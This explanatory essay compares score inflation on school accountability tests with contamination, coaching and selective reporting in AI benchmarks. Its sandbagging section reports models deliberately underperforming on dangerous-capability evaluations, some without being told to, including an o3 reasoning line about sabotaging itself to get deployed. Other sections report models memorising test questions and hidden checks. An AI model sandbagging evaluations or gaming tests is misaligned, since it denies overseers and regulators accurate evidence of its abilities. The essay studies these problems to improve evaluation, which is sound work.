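Varied questions also make it harder to compare one year with another, because the comparison requires agencies to repeat some questions as anchors. Anchors resemble the rest of the test, so they become inflated along with it. Koretz considers using more unusual questions as anchors, but teachers would remember them more easily and they would represent the rest of the test less well. The comparison can also change considerably depending on which questions the agency repeats. Koretz knows of no solution and thinks this may be the hardest problem.

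In 2009 the economist Eric Hanushek proposed building a very large bank of questions and giving each pupil a random selection. The state could publish the bank, because learning thousands of varied questions would amount to learning the subject. Neal points out that the result depends on how the state builds the bank. If it tries out every question beforehand and keeps only those that fit its guidelines, it can compare results across years, but test preparation companies will work out the guidelines. If it encourages question writers to experiment and skips the trials, coaching becomes much harder, but the scores can only rank the pupils who took that year's test.

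Giving pupils different questions can also make a test broader without making it longer. If a school uses ten booklets with ten different questions in each, every pupil answers ten questions but the school's result covers a hundred. Many states already give all pupils a common set of questions and add others that vary between booklets. Koretz suggests using the common set to score pupils and only the varying questions to score schools. Those questions could then be more unusual, though pupils might have to spend longer on the test.

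### Separate tests for pupils and teachers

Neal proposes using separate tests to track achievement and to reward teachers. A conventional test with no stakes would track pupils' achievement from year to year. A second test would have new questions and formats every time, and its results would determine teachers' rewards. This test wouldn't need to be comparable with last year's, because it would only have to rank pupils who took it at the same time. He compares this to professors who write a new exam every year and grade on a curve.

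Koretz raises several objections. Teachers would want the two tests to cover much the same material, but separating them achieves less the more alike they are. Testing time would roughly double. Pupils might not try on a test that affects only their teachers. And the test without stakes might acquire them, since newspapers and school boards can put pressure on teachers without any formal penalty.

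Neal and Gadi Barlevy devised a scheme called pay for percentile, which bases teachers' bonuses only on ranks. Each pupil competes with pupils elsewhere who had similar scores at the start of the year. A pupil who outscores 70 of 100 such pupils at the end adds a 70 to the teacher's record, and the teacher's bonus depends on the class average. A teacher of weak pupils can do as well as a teacher of strong ones. There is no pass mark, so teachers have no special reason to favor pupils near one. Because only ranks count, stretching or compressing the test's scale doesn't change the bonuses.

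Ranking alone doesn't prevent coaching. If the test is predictable, a teacher who drills pupils will still beat one who doesn't, and if every teacher drills them, the ranks stay the same but all the pupils lose lesson time. But ranking does let test designers use unpredictable questions. It can't show whether pupils as a whole have improved, because the average rank is always the same, so the state still needs the other test.

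In early 2015 Koretz knew of no trial of Neal's proposal. Researchers have since published several trials of the payment method, with mixed results:

- In western China, Prashant Loyalka and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 216 schools to different bonus schemes or none. Pay for percentile raised mathematics scores more than bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain, and pupils across the class benefited.
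- In Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper compared it with a simpler scheme that paid teachers for each skill level a pupil reached. Both raised scores, and the simpler scheme worked at least as well.
- In rural Uganda, a team that included Neal found no overall improvement in mathematics, but fewer pupils dropped out. Scores did improve in schools that had textbooks.

The trials lasted only a year or two, so teachers had little time to learn to coach for the tests. The trials show that teachers can respond to rank-based pay, but not that the system would resist inflation after ten years of use.

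### Surveys with no stakes

A country can also keep its high-stakes tests unchanged and check their results against a sample survey. NAEP does this in the United States, but the government has cut back the agency that runs it, the National Center for Education Statistics. In February 2025 the Education Department cancelled that year's long-term trend test of 17-year-olds and put the official in charge of NAEP on leave. In March it cut the center's staff from about 100 to three. In April NAEP's governing board dropped about a dozen tests planned for the years up to 2032.

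The board kept the fourth- and eighth-grade reading and mathematics tests given every two years, including the 2026 round. Federal law requires these tests, and they are the ones researchers mostly use to audit state tests. The more immediate danger to audits is therefore that too few experts remain to keep NAEP's results comparable, rather than that NAEP will disappear. A small mistake would matter, because state scores have been outpacing NAEP scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations every two years.

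Ofqual, England's exam regulator, introduced the National Reference Test in 2017. A sample of pupils from about 300 schools take a short test in English or mathematics a few months before their GCSEs, the national exams at 16. The questions stay secret and change little from year to year. Pupils and schools get no results, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

England had already limited grade inflation in GCSEs by setting grade boundaries so that year groups with similar earlier results got similar grades. This stops grades from drifting upwards, but it also hides real improvement. The reference test gives Ofqual evidence about whether a year group has actually improved and deserves more high grades. It is a weaker check on teaching to the test. Its questions cover the GCSE curriculum and pupils take it at the height of their exam preparation, so coaching for the GCSE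 could raise scores on both.

### Inspectors, targets and other indicators

States could also rely less on tests. In 2005 Koretz recommended attainable targets, several measures of performance and a larger role for professional judgment, as well as better tests.

Attainable targets reduce the temptation to take shortcuts. A school that has to raise its pass rate by two points may manage it through better teaching, but one that has to raise it by twenty probably can't. But if this year's result determines next year's target, a school has reason not to improve too quickly.

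Using several indicators makes it harder for a school to do well by manipulating only one. But it can manipulate the others too, and some are easier to falsify than a test score. In the early 2000s, Houston won praise for its low dropout rates. State auditors then examined the records of about 5,500 pupils who had left 16 of its schools, and found that more than half should have been counted as dropouts but weren't. Many states now include attendance in their school ratings, which gives staff a reason to mark absent pupils present.

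Inspectors can see things that tests miss, such as whether a class spends its lessons on old exam papers. Schools can change what they do during a visit, so England's inspectors give very little notice. Iftikhar Hussain (2015) found that inspectors' ratings helped identify effective schools even after he allowed for test scores. English primary schools that failed an inspection later raised their pupils' scores, and he found no evidence that they did so by gaming the tests. But inspectors also look at a school's results, so inflated scores can influence their judgment.

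Inspectors may also be too generous. Neal suggests making them rank schools against each other, so that they can't rate every school above average. That would stop ratings from creeping up, but an inspector could still put a favorite school first.

A trial in Rwanda combined several of these ideas. Half of a teacher's rating came from a version of pay for percentile, and the rest from attendance, lesson planning and observed teaching. Clare Leaver and colleagues (2021) found that by the second year pupils learned more under this scheme than under fixed pay. The trial can't show which part of the rating was responsible.

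### Why states have changed so little

Koretz wrote in 2015 that he could find only two published test designs meant specifically to reduce inflation, Neal's and his own. He had been responsible for all four pilots of self-monitoring tests. The Institute of Education Sciences, the US Education Department's research arm, funded the wider project with a grant of about $1.6 million that ended in 2016, according to its *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*.

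Cost is part of the explanation, because state education departments are often short of money. Fear of complaints about unfamiliar questions is another part.

The main obstacle is that nobody running the system gains from finding inflation. Teachers, principals and state superintendents all look better when scores rise quickly. Koretz and Béguin write that self-monitoring tests "can only have a neutral or negative effect on score gains" over the medium term. New York agreed to the pilots only after NAEP results had made the state's own results hard to defend. Koretz says that officials in at least three states refused him data and told him they did so because of the risk of unwanted findings.

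Koretz and Béguin think either policy must change or an independent body with no interest in higher scores must get involved. Koretz also thinks testing experts could apply pressure themselves. States rely on the claim that their tests meet professional standards, partly to defend the tests in court. If those standards required regular checks for inflation, a state that refused to check would find its tests harder to defend.

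## What do fresh tests show about AI benchmark scores?

Researchers can audit an AI benchmark without the official permission that Koretz needed in New York. They can write new questions, send them to a model over the internet and have its score within hours. They usually suspect contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data. This happens easily because developers train language models on much of the public web, where many benchmarks are posted.

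Most of these checks compare models' scores on the old and new questions, while audits of school tests compare how much scores rose on each test over time. A lower score on the new questions may therefore only mean that they are harder. The strength of the evidence depends on how well researchers rule this out.

### New questions matched to an old benchmark

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost a decade on ImageNet, a test of whether a program can name the object in a photograph, and had repeatedly tuned their programs on the same test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images by repeating the original selection process, using the same photo website, a similar period and the same instructions for labellers. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, and the best program dropped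 from 83% to 72%.

The ranking of the programs barely changed, however, and each extra point on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. On that trend, a program that scored 60% on the old images would score about 46% on the new ones, and a program that scored 80% would score about 69%. If researchers had been fitting their programs to particular test images, the later programs should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could almost recover the old scores by using only the easiest ones. School audits compare gains, and by that measure ImageNet shows no sign of inflation.

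The first large check of this kind on language models, which used OpenAI's 2021 set of grade-school word problems, GSM8K, was less reassuring. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The new problems matched the old ones in number of steps and size of answer. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a set of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People working against the clock solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in models' scores on the new problems.

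Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral scored lower. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised the questions. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Even the affected models could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

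Like the parallel form in the district that Koretz and his colleagues studied, GSM1k can reveal leaked questions but not coaching. A model trained on thousands of similar word problems should do well on GSM1k too.

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of new questions and added a control. An AI model turns each old problem into a template and writes a program that calculates the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a template that works with any names and suitable numbers. They applied this method to the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, and tested 16 models. Average accuracy fell from 84.5% on the original problems to 70.3% on the new versions, and every model did worse.

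New numbers can make a problem harder, but the same procedure hardly changed scores on GSM8K, which is widely known but now easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard as the AIME but has circulated much less. Scores on the 2025 AIME, which had been public for a shorter time, fell about half as much as scores on the 2024 AIME. The drop therefore appeared where problems were both hard and well known, as we would expect if familiarity had raised the original scores.

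In two of the failures that Cheng and colleagues describe, a model reused a feature of the original solution in a case where it no longer worked, much like a pupil who has memorised the 3-4-5 triangle. However, the AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the study's margins of error reflect differences between models, not chance in which problems were on the test.

Scores on coding tasks drop by similar amounts. *TestJack* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 original programming tasks with hand-written checks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 of these tasks with scores on modified versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. This comparison had no control like Beyond-AIME, so some of the drop may be because the modified versions are harder.

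Rewording questions has milder effects. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks. Scores changed, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same, as it had on ImageNet.

### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a very small sample, but such a complete split would almost never happen by luck. However, the newer problems may have been harder.

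Several benchmarks now add new problems continually so that researchers can repeat this comparison. Two of them, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, keep collecting recent software bugs (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a private test built from six months of new research papers at a time. Models must put passages in order, fill in gaps or predict what comes next.

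New questions can also show that an improvement is real. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that a new training method raised one model's score on the 2026 AIME from 5.3% to 17.8%. The model came out in September 2024, before the exam was given, so its original training can't have included the questions. Still, the gain amounts to fewer than four problems on a 30-problem exam.

New contest problems often resemble old ones, as New York's test questions did, so a dated test is still a parallel form. Each question is also useful only briefly, because the next model's training data may include it.

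### Looking for the leaked questions themselves

Researchers can also check whether a model reproduces test questions that aren't in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this with four base models, which have completed the first and largest stage of training but have not yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with the correct reference answer.

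The table shows the results for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the average score across 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
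| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from first place to last. It had also reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the original problems, which it could hardly have done by reasoning. The adjusted scores in the last column understate ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. On HumanEval, for example, the adjustment cuts ERNIE-5.5-Flash's score from 100% to under 4%. A low leakage figure doesn't prove that a model's training data was clean either, because the model may have seen questions that it doesn't reproduce.

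Later stages of training can also leak information about a test. Terminal-Bench gives models tasks to complete on a computer and checks their work with hidden tests. In the same study, another AI model counted 9 of 63 tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. On one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro could list the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. This may be partly a good guess, since vocal ranges are fairly standard in choral music.

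Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more indirectly how far a score depends on leaked clues. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* compares the culture around benchmarks to exam-driven schooling. In the baseline condition, one copy of a model passes on a multiple-choice question as completely as it can to a second copy, which has to answer without seeing the original. In the noisy condition, between one and nine copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees only their combined output.

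Questions damaged with noise shouldn't be easier than intact ones. If a model does better with them, Song and colleagues argue, the fragments have probably helped it remember the question. They tested 12 models on 100 questions. With one noisy copy, 5 of the 12 models beat their own baseline, and with eight copies 10 did. Across all settings, models scored higher with the noisy version in 62 of 108 comparisons. The number of answers that changed from wrong to right rose from 112 with one copy to 180 with nine, while the number that changed from right to wrong fell from 150 to 116.

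A simpler explanation for this pattern is that nine damaged copies may together preserve more of a question than one badly made copy that was supposed to be intact. Some of the baselines were very poor. Qwen3.5-35B scored 16% in the baseline condition, which is worse than guessing if the questions had four options. It scored 42% with nine noisy copies, but zero with six, seven or eight. Even random guessing would almost never get all 100 questions wrong, so something other than knowledge, perhaps the answer format, must have affected the results.

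The study also counts a win by a single question as a violation, and all four of Seed-1.6-Flash's violations were that small. Song and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with newly written questions. If models also did better on damaged versions of those, memorization couldn't explain it. Without that control, the study is weak evidence of contamination.

### Practising the task without the questions

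A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without leaked questions by training it on the same kind of task. If the benchmark consists of multiple-choice science questions, training on thousands of others helps. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who examined this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), don't regard it as cheating, but it makes comparisons between models misleading because some developers do much more of it than others.

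One solution is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Suppose one model scores 55% and another 70%, but both score 75% after the same extra training. The original 15-point gap then reflected how much each model had already trained on the task. When researchers applied this method to older and newer models on two popular benchmarks, the newer models largely lost their advantage over older ones trained with similar computing power.

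An experiment in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) shows how this differs from contamination. The researchers trained a clean model for comparison, partly on 660 practice questions from GSM8K. They then created a contaminated model by training the clean one further on material that included 660 of the actual test questions. A search for leaked test questions should find none in the clean model's training data, even though that model was also trained on practice questions for the test.

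Training a model on the test task is like reallocation or coaching in schools. It may make the model better at arithmetic or only better at giving answers in the expected form, and new questions in the same format can't show which.

### Two faults in one coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for some time. It contains 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects, and a fix counts if it passes tests hidden from the model. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had found two faults that push scores in opposite directions.

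The first fault is that some tests reject correct work. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name or checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI chose these problems because they were difficult, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass those, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

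The second fault is contamination. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs that they had been trained on the problems. All three could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Google's model produced both for one task when given only the task's ID number.

Faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gains from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included that option and roughly when the project had added it. A pupil would be in the same position if the marking scheme required a phrase that appeared only in a leaked answer key.

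OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful progress in real software development. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because OpenAI didn't estimate how many of the models' points came from memory. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task had rejected correct work, no model could have scored above about 70% without cheating, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. They did so partly because some tests were too lenient and accepted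 incomplete fixes.

Some models had found the answers online. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the official fix from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. They then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and cut off internet access during the test. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the remaining 642, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. These high scores therefore didn't depend on looking up answers. However, the repairs also made many tasks clearer, and models could still use anything they had memorised during training.

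### Gains on tests that developers couldn't see

Models have also improved quickly on private tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps the games it uses for scoring private. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score by a leading model at the March 2026 release as 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons.

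Leaked answers are unlikely to explain such a large rise on hidden games. But developers knew what kind of game to expect and could have trained models on similar ones, so some of the gain may come from practice at the task. The surrounding software also affects scores. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working information.

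A smaller experiment, *Benchmark Factory* (2026), further limited the opportunity for practice. It used Anthropic's models to build five new benchmarks, then drew 552 new tasks and gave them to two of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, so the newer model was better on tasks that OpenAI couldn't have prepared it for. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.4 more often produced no output, which counted as a failure. Among runs that produced output, the gap was about 3.5 points.

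A low score on a new test doesn't show that the old scores were inflated. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can find bugs in software by using it, and the best of 15 systems passed 59% of its 200 tasks. That is far below the scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but finding an unknown bug is a different skill from fixing one that someone has described.

### Do the scores carry over to real work?

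People who buy an AI coding system mostly want to know how well it will work in their own projects. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of several projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject good human work. The systems dated from 2024 and 2025, and they could not revise their fixes after criticism, as human programmers normally can.

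Real work also involves other people. *SWE-Touch* (2026) simulated a user who edits the code while the AI system works on it. Average scores fell by 4.9 points on 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and by 3.4 points on 25 tasks from DeepSWE. These losses are modest, but a simulated user may be easier to work with than a real one.

METR also measured working speed directly in a 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code well. A follow-up with later tools suggested a speed-up, but so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI that METR considered the estimate unreliable.

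## Which lessons from schools apply to AI developers?

Gains on school tests and AI benchmarks can both partly disappear when students or models are given different questions. But the gains may have different causes and need different remedies, so some lessons from schools apply to AI better than others.

| In schools | In AI development | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Developer | Partial | Both gain from higher scores, but developers often choose and run their own tests |
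| Pupil | Model | Weak | A model can memorise a whole test, and testers can repeat a test as often as they like |
| Reallocation | Choice of training data | Strong | Extra practice on tested skills makes a score overstate the rest, though developers can buy more computing power instead of cutting other material |
| Coaching | Tuning to a question format | Strong | Scores rise because of the format, with little gain in the skill |
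| Cheating | Training on the answers | Partial | The effect on scores is the same, but a developer can do it by accident |
| Excluded pupils | Unreported results | Partial | Both hide weak results, but developers face fewer rules about what to report |

AI developers are under pressure to score well, even though a low score doesn't get a company closed. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reports that Google's chief executive announced a score of 90.0% for a Gemini model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Mark Zuckerberg soon cited a score of about 82 for Meta's Llama. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical publications for the European Commission's research centre, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI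 benchmark.

Reiter (2025) argues in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks?* that companies see benchmarks as marketing. He says a good score raises a company's valuation, and doubts from academics don't lower it. Kentucky's education officials had much the same incentive.

### What carries over

A benchmark is a sample, like the forty-word vocabulary test, and practising on it makes it weaker evidence in the same way. A professional exam may also be a poor sample of the job, even if nobody practises for it. Eriksson and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day".

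Many benchmarks are also more predictable than any state test. New York's teachers had to work out from past tests what might be on the next one, while anyone can download a public benchmark and read every question. Eriksson and colleagues add that instructions for scoring well on particular benchmarks circulate online, as practice books do for school tests.

A developer can inflate a score without cheating, for example by training a model on practice questions in the benchmark's format. Sometimes the inflation is unintentional. One program appeared to be very good at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays because it recognised chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images that showed drains. New York's pupils could use a similar shortcut by matching the word "mass" in a question with "scale" in the answer.

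Real and inflated gains can also occur together, as they did in Texas. AI models have improved on private tests, but several have also scored lower on rewritten versions of public tests than on the originals. A model may therefore have improved despite evidence of contamination, and a good result on a private test doesn't show that its public scores are accurate.

School research also suggests that AI researchers may be missing some score inflation. To check for it, they often write new questions in the same style as the old ones. That check would have found nothing wrong in the district that Koretz and his colleagues studied, where the inflation showed up only on less similar tests. To find out whether a developer had coached a model for the benchmark, researchers would need to test the same skill in an unfamiliar way.

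### Where the comparison breaks down

A model can memorise a whole benchmark word for word, whereas a pupil might memorise a few old questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-4 correctly supplied a missing answer option from MMLU questions 57% of the time. Some options are easy to guess from the others, so this doesn't mean GPT-4 had memorised 57% of the questions, but the rate would be surprisingly high for a model that had never seen any of them.

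Developers can also train on test questions without knowing it, whereas a teacher who changes answer sheets does so knowingly. Song and colleagues say that deleting exact copies from the training data isn't enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can remain. Developers could at least disclose the overlap they find between training and test data, but Eriksson and colleagues report that developers had done so for only 9 of 30 models.

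Models are easy to retest, so auditors can give one a hundred versions of a question in an afternoon, without the earlier versions affecting its later answers. But developers can also run a benchmark many times and publish the best result. If a model's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will typically be about 3 points above its average.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that AI tests lack the proctors, identity checks and appeals of high-stakes human exams. Teams can train on test questions, submit as many times as they like or report only their best results, often without breaking current norms.

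States write school tests and set the rules for them, whereas AI developers often choose their own tests, run them and decide which results to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conflict of interest in safety testing, where a company that wants to release its model quickly also judges whether it is too dangerous to release. Outsiders may be unable to check the results. A study cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that only four of 24 leading language model benchmarks provided scripts for replicating their results.

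Selective reporting can leave gaps even when every published number is correct. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish safety results from both before and after adding safeguards. The first set shows the worst the model could do, and the second shows whether the safeguards work. Most companies report only one set, whereas US states must test 95% of their pupils.

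Customers of AI companies have an advantage over parents because they can try the product. A software firm can use two models on its own code for a week and keep the better one, regardless of their benchmark scores. But customers can misjudge what they see. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. A week of use also can't reveal much about rare failures, or about dangerous abilities that the customer has no reason to look for.

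### Exams written for people

Some benchmarks use exams designed for people, but the same score can mean something different when a model gets it. Davis (2018) explains in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* that exam writers leave out whatever every pupil already knows. The magazine in Koretz's example left "bath" off its vocabulary test for the same reason. The omission doesn't matter for people, because anyone who can solve physics problems also knows that a watermelon won't fit in a sandwich bag, but Davis argues that a program could pass the exam without knowing that.

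He classified the 75 questions in a practice version of the SAT physics test. Only eight required knowledge of the everyday world, and most of those needed very little.

Other questions rewarded tricks. A New York science test for fourth-graders gave the noon temperatures on four Wednesdays as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and asked pupils to predict the next one. The expected answer was 54, which a program can get by continuing the sequence, without knowing that weather doesn't follow such patterns. Davis also noticed that the state used very similar questions from year to year and warned that programs trained on past tests would get unrealistically high scores. Koretz and his colleagues found the same problem in the state's mathematics tests.

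Davis wrote before today's language models, which can deal with watermelons and sandwich bags. His point about validity still holds, because research on what an exam score measures in teenagers doesn't show what it measures in a model. The public may assume that the score means the same thing for both. When researchers reported that an AI system called ConceptNet had the verbal IQ of a four-year-old, headlines said it was as smart as a four-year-old, even though it couldn't chat or make up a story.

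### Is the precedent useful or misleading?

The best argument that schools are a misleading precedent is that AI researchers don't need a precedent, because they can test a model directly and right away, while education researchers waited years for the next round of NAEP. Score inflation in schools also does harm largely because class time is limited, so an hour of test practice takes an hour away from something else. An AI developer can often use more computing power to add the extra practice without changing the rest of the training. Customers who can try a product also have less need of its test scores.

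Several differences between AI and schools make score inflation easier for AI developers. A model can memorize a test perfectly, and its developer can run the test twenty times and report the best result. Teachers can't do either with pupils. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue that AI intensifies the problems of coaching and exposed questions. For example, a model may learn to write "I may be wrong" without getting better at judging when it is wrong. AI models are also cheap to test, but that helps only if someone independent runs the tests and publishes the results.

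Which argument is stronger depends on who uses the scores. A company choosing a coding assistant can run its own trial and largely ignore the precedent from schools. An investor or regulator who relies on published scores is in much the same position as a state legislator reading test results in the 1990s.

### When a low score pays

Some tests give developers a reason to score badly. A high score on a test of dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, can delay a model's release or lead to restrictions. Under the EU's AI Act, officials will also use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks".

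Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". In 2024 experiments described by Eriksson and colleagues, Teun van der Weij and others prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The models did, and still scored normally on harmless tests. The researchers also showed that a developer could train a model to hit a particular score.

A model may also underperform without anyone telling it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models scored lower after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

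Developers can get a low score without sabotage if they don't try hard to get a high one. Testers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform at its best, for example by improving its instructions or giving it better tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of doing too little elicitation and so underestimating what their models can do. It adds that the companies share too little for outsiders to tell how large the error is.

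English primary schools had a similar incentive. Infant schools teach children only up to age seven, so they wanted good results at that age. Primary schools that kept children until 11 were judged on progress between seven and 11, so a low score at seven helped them.

FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) compared infant schools with all-through primaries. While outsiders marked the tests for seven-year-olds, infant schools' results were only slightly higher. After 2003, when teachers began assessing their own pupils, the gap widened sharply, mainly because primary schools gave lower marks, especially to strong pupils. When an infant school became part of an all-through primary, its apparent advantage faded.

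The Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015) describes a later government experiment on a planned assessment of children starting school at four or five. The experiment randomly divided 153 schools, with 5,368 eligible pupils, into two groups. Schools in one group were told that the results would serve as a baseline for holding schools to account, and schools in the other were told that the results would only help teachers.

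Average scores were 61.8 in the accountability group and 64.5 in the other. But pupils in the same school tend to have similar scores, so the 5,368 pupils provide less evidence than 5,368 independent scores would. After allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.2 marks lower to 0.8 marks higher for the accountability group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Independent testers also retested 250 of the children later. If teachers had held scores down by 2.7 marks, the accountability group should have improved by about 2.7 marks more than the other group. It improved by only 0.6 marks more, though the retest was too small to be conclusive.

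Tes' *‘Gaming’ warning over high-stakes baseline assessments* reports that a small minority of schools admitted they would stop giving pupils the benefit of the doubt, so that later progress would look better. The Key's *Primary progress measures* explains that from 2027/28, official progress measures will start from the assessment at school entry instead of the one at age seven. Schools will still have an incentive to score pupils low, but at an earlier age.

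Schools and developers are closely comparable here, because in both cases people with discretion over a test can benefit from a low result. The comparison is weak for models that lower their own scores, since four-year-olds don't know which result their school wants. The two kinds of English school had similar results when outsiders did the marking, so developers probably shouldn't be the only ones testing their own models for dangerous skills.

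### How much should each question count?

Most benchmarks give every question equal weight. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should choose the weights with more care, because the weights affect what developers work on. The paper adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks, with the benchmark's designer as the employer and an AI developer as the worker.

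The designer first announces how much each question counts. The lab then decides how much to spend on activities such as pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The lab wants a high score, but it dislikes costs and the risk that a training run will turn out badly. The best weights are:

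v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v* | The best weights, one for each question |
| w | How much society values improvement on each question |
| M | How much weight on one question raises expected scores on that question and the others, given what improvement costs |
| Σ | How much scores vary by chance, and how far they vary together |
| r | How strongly the lab dislikes risk |

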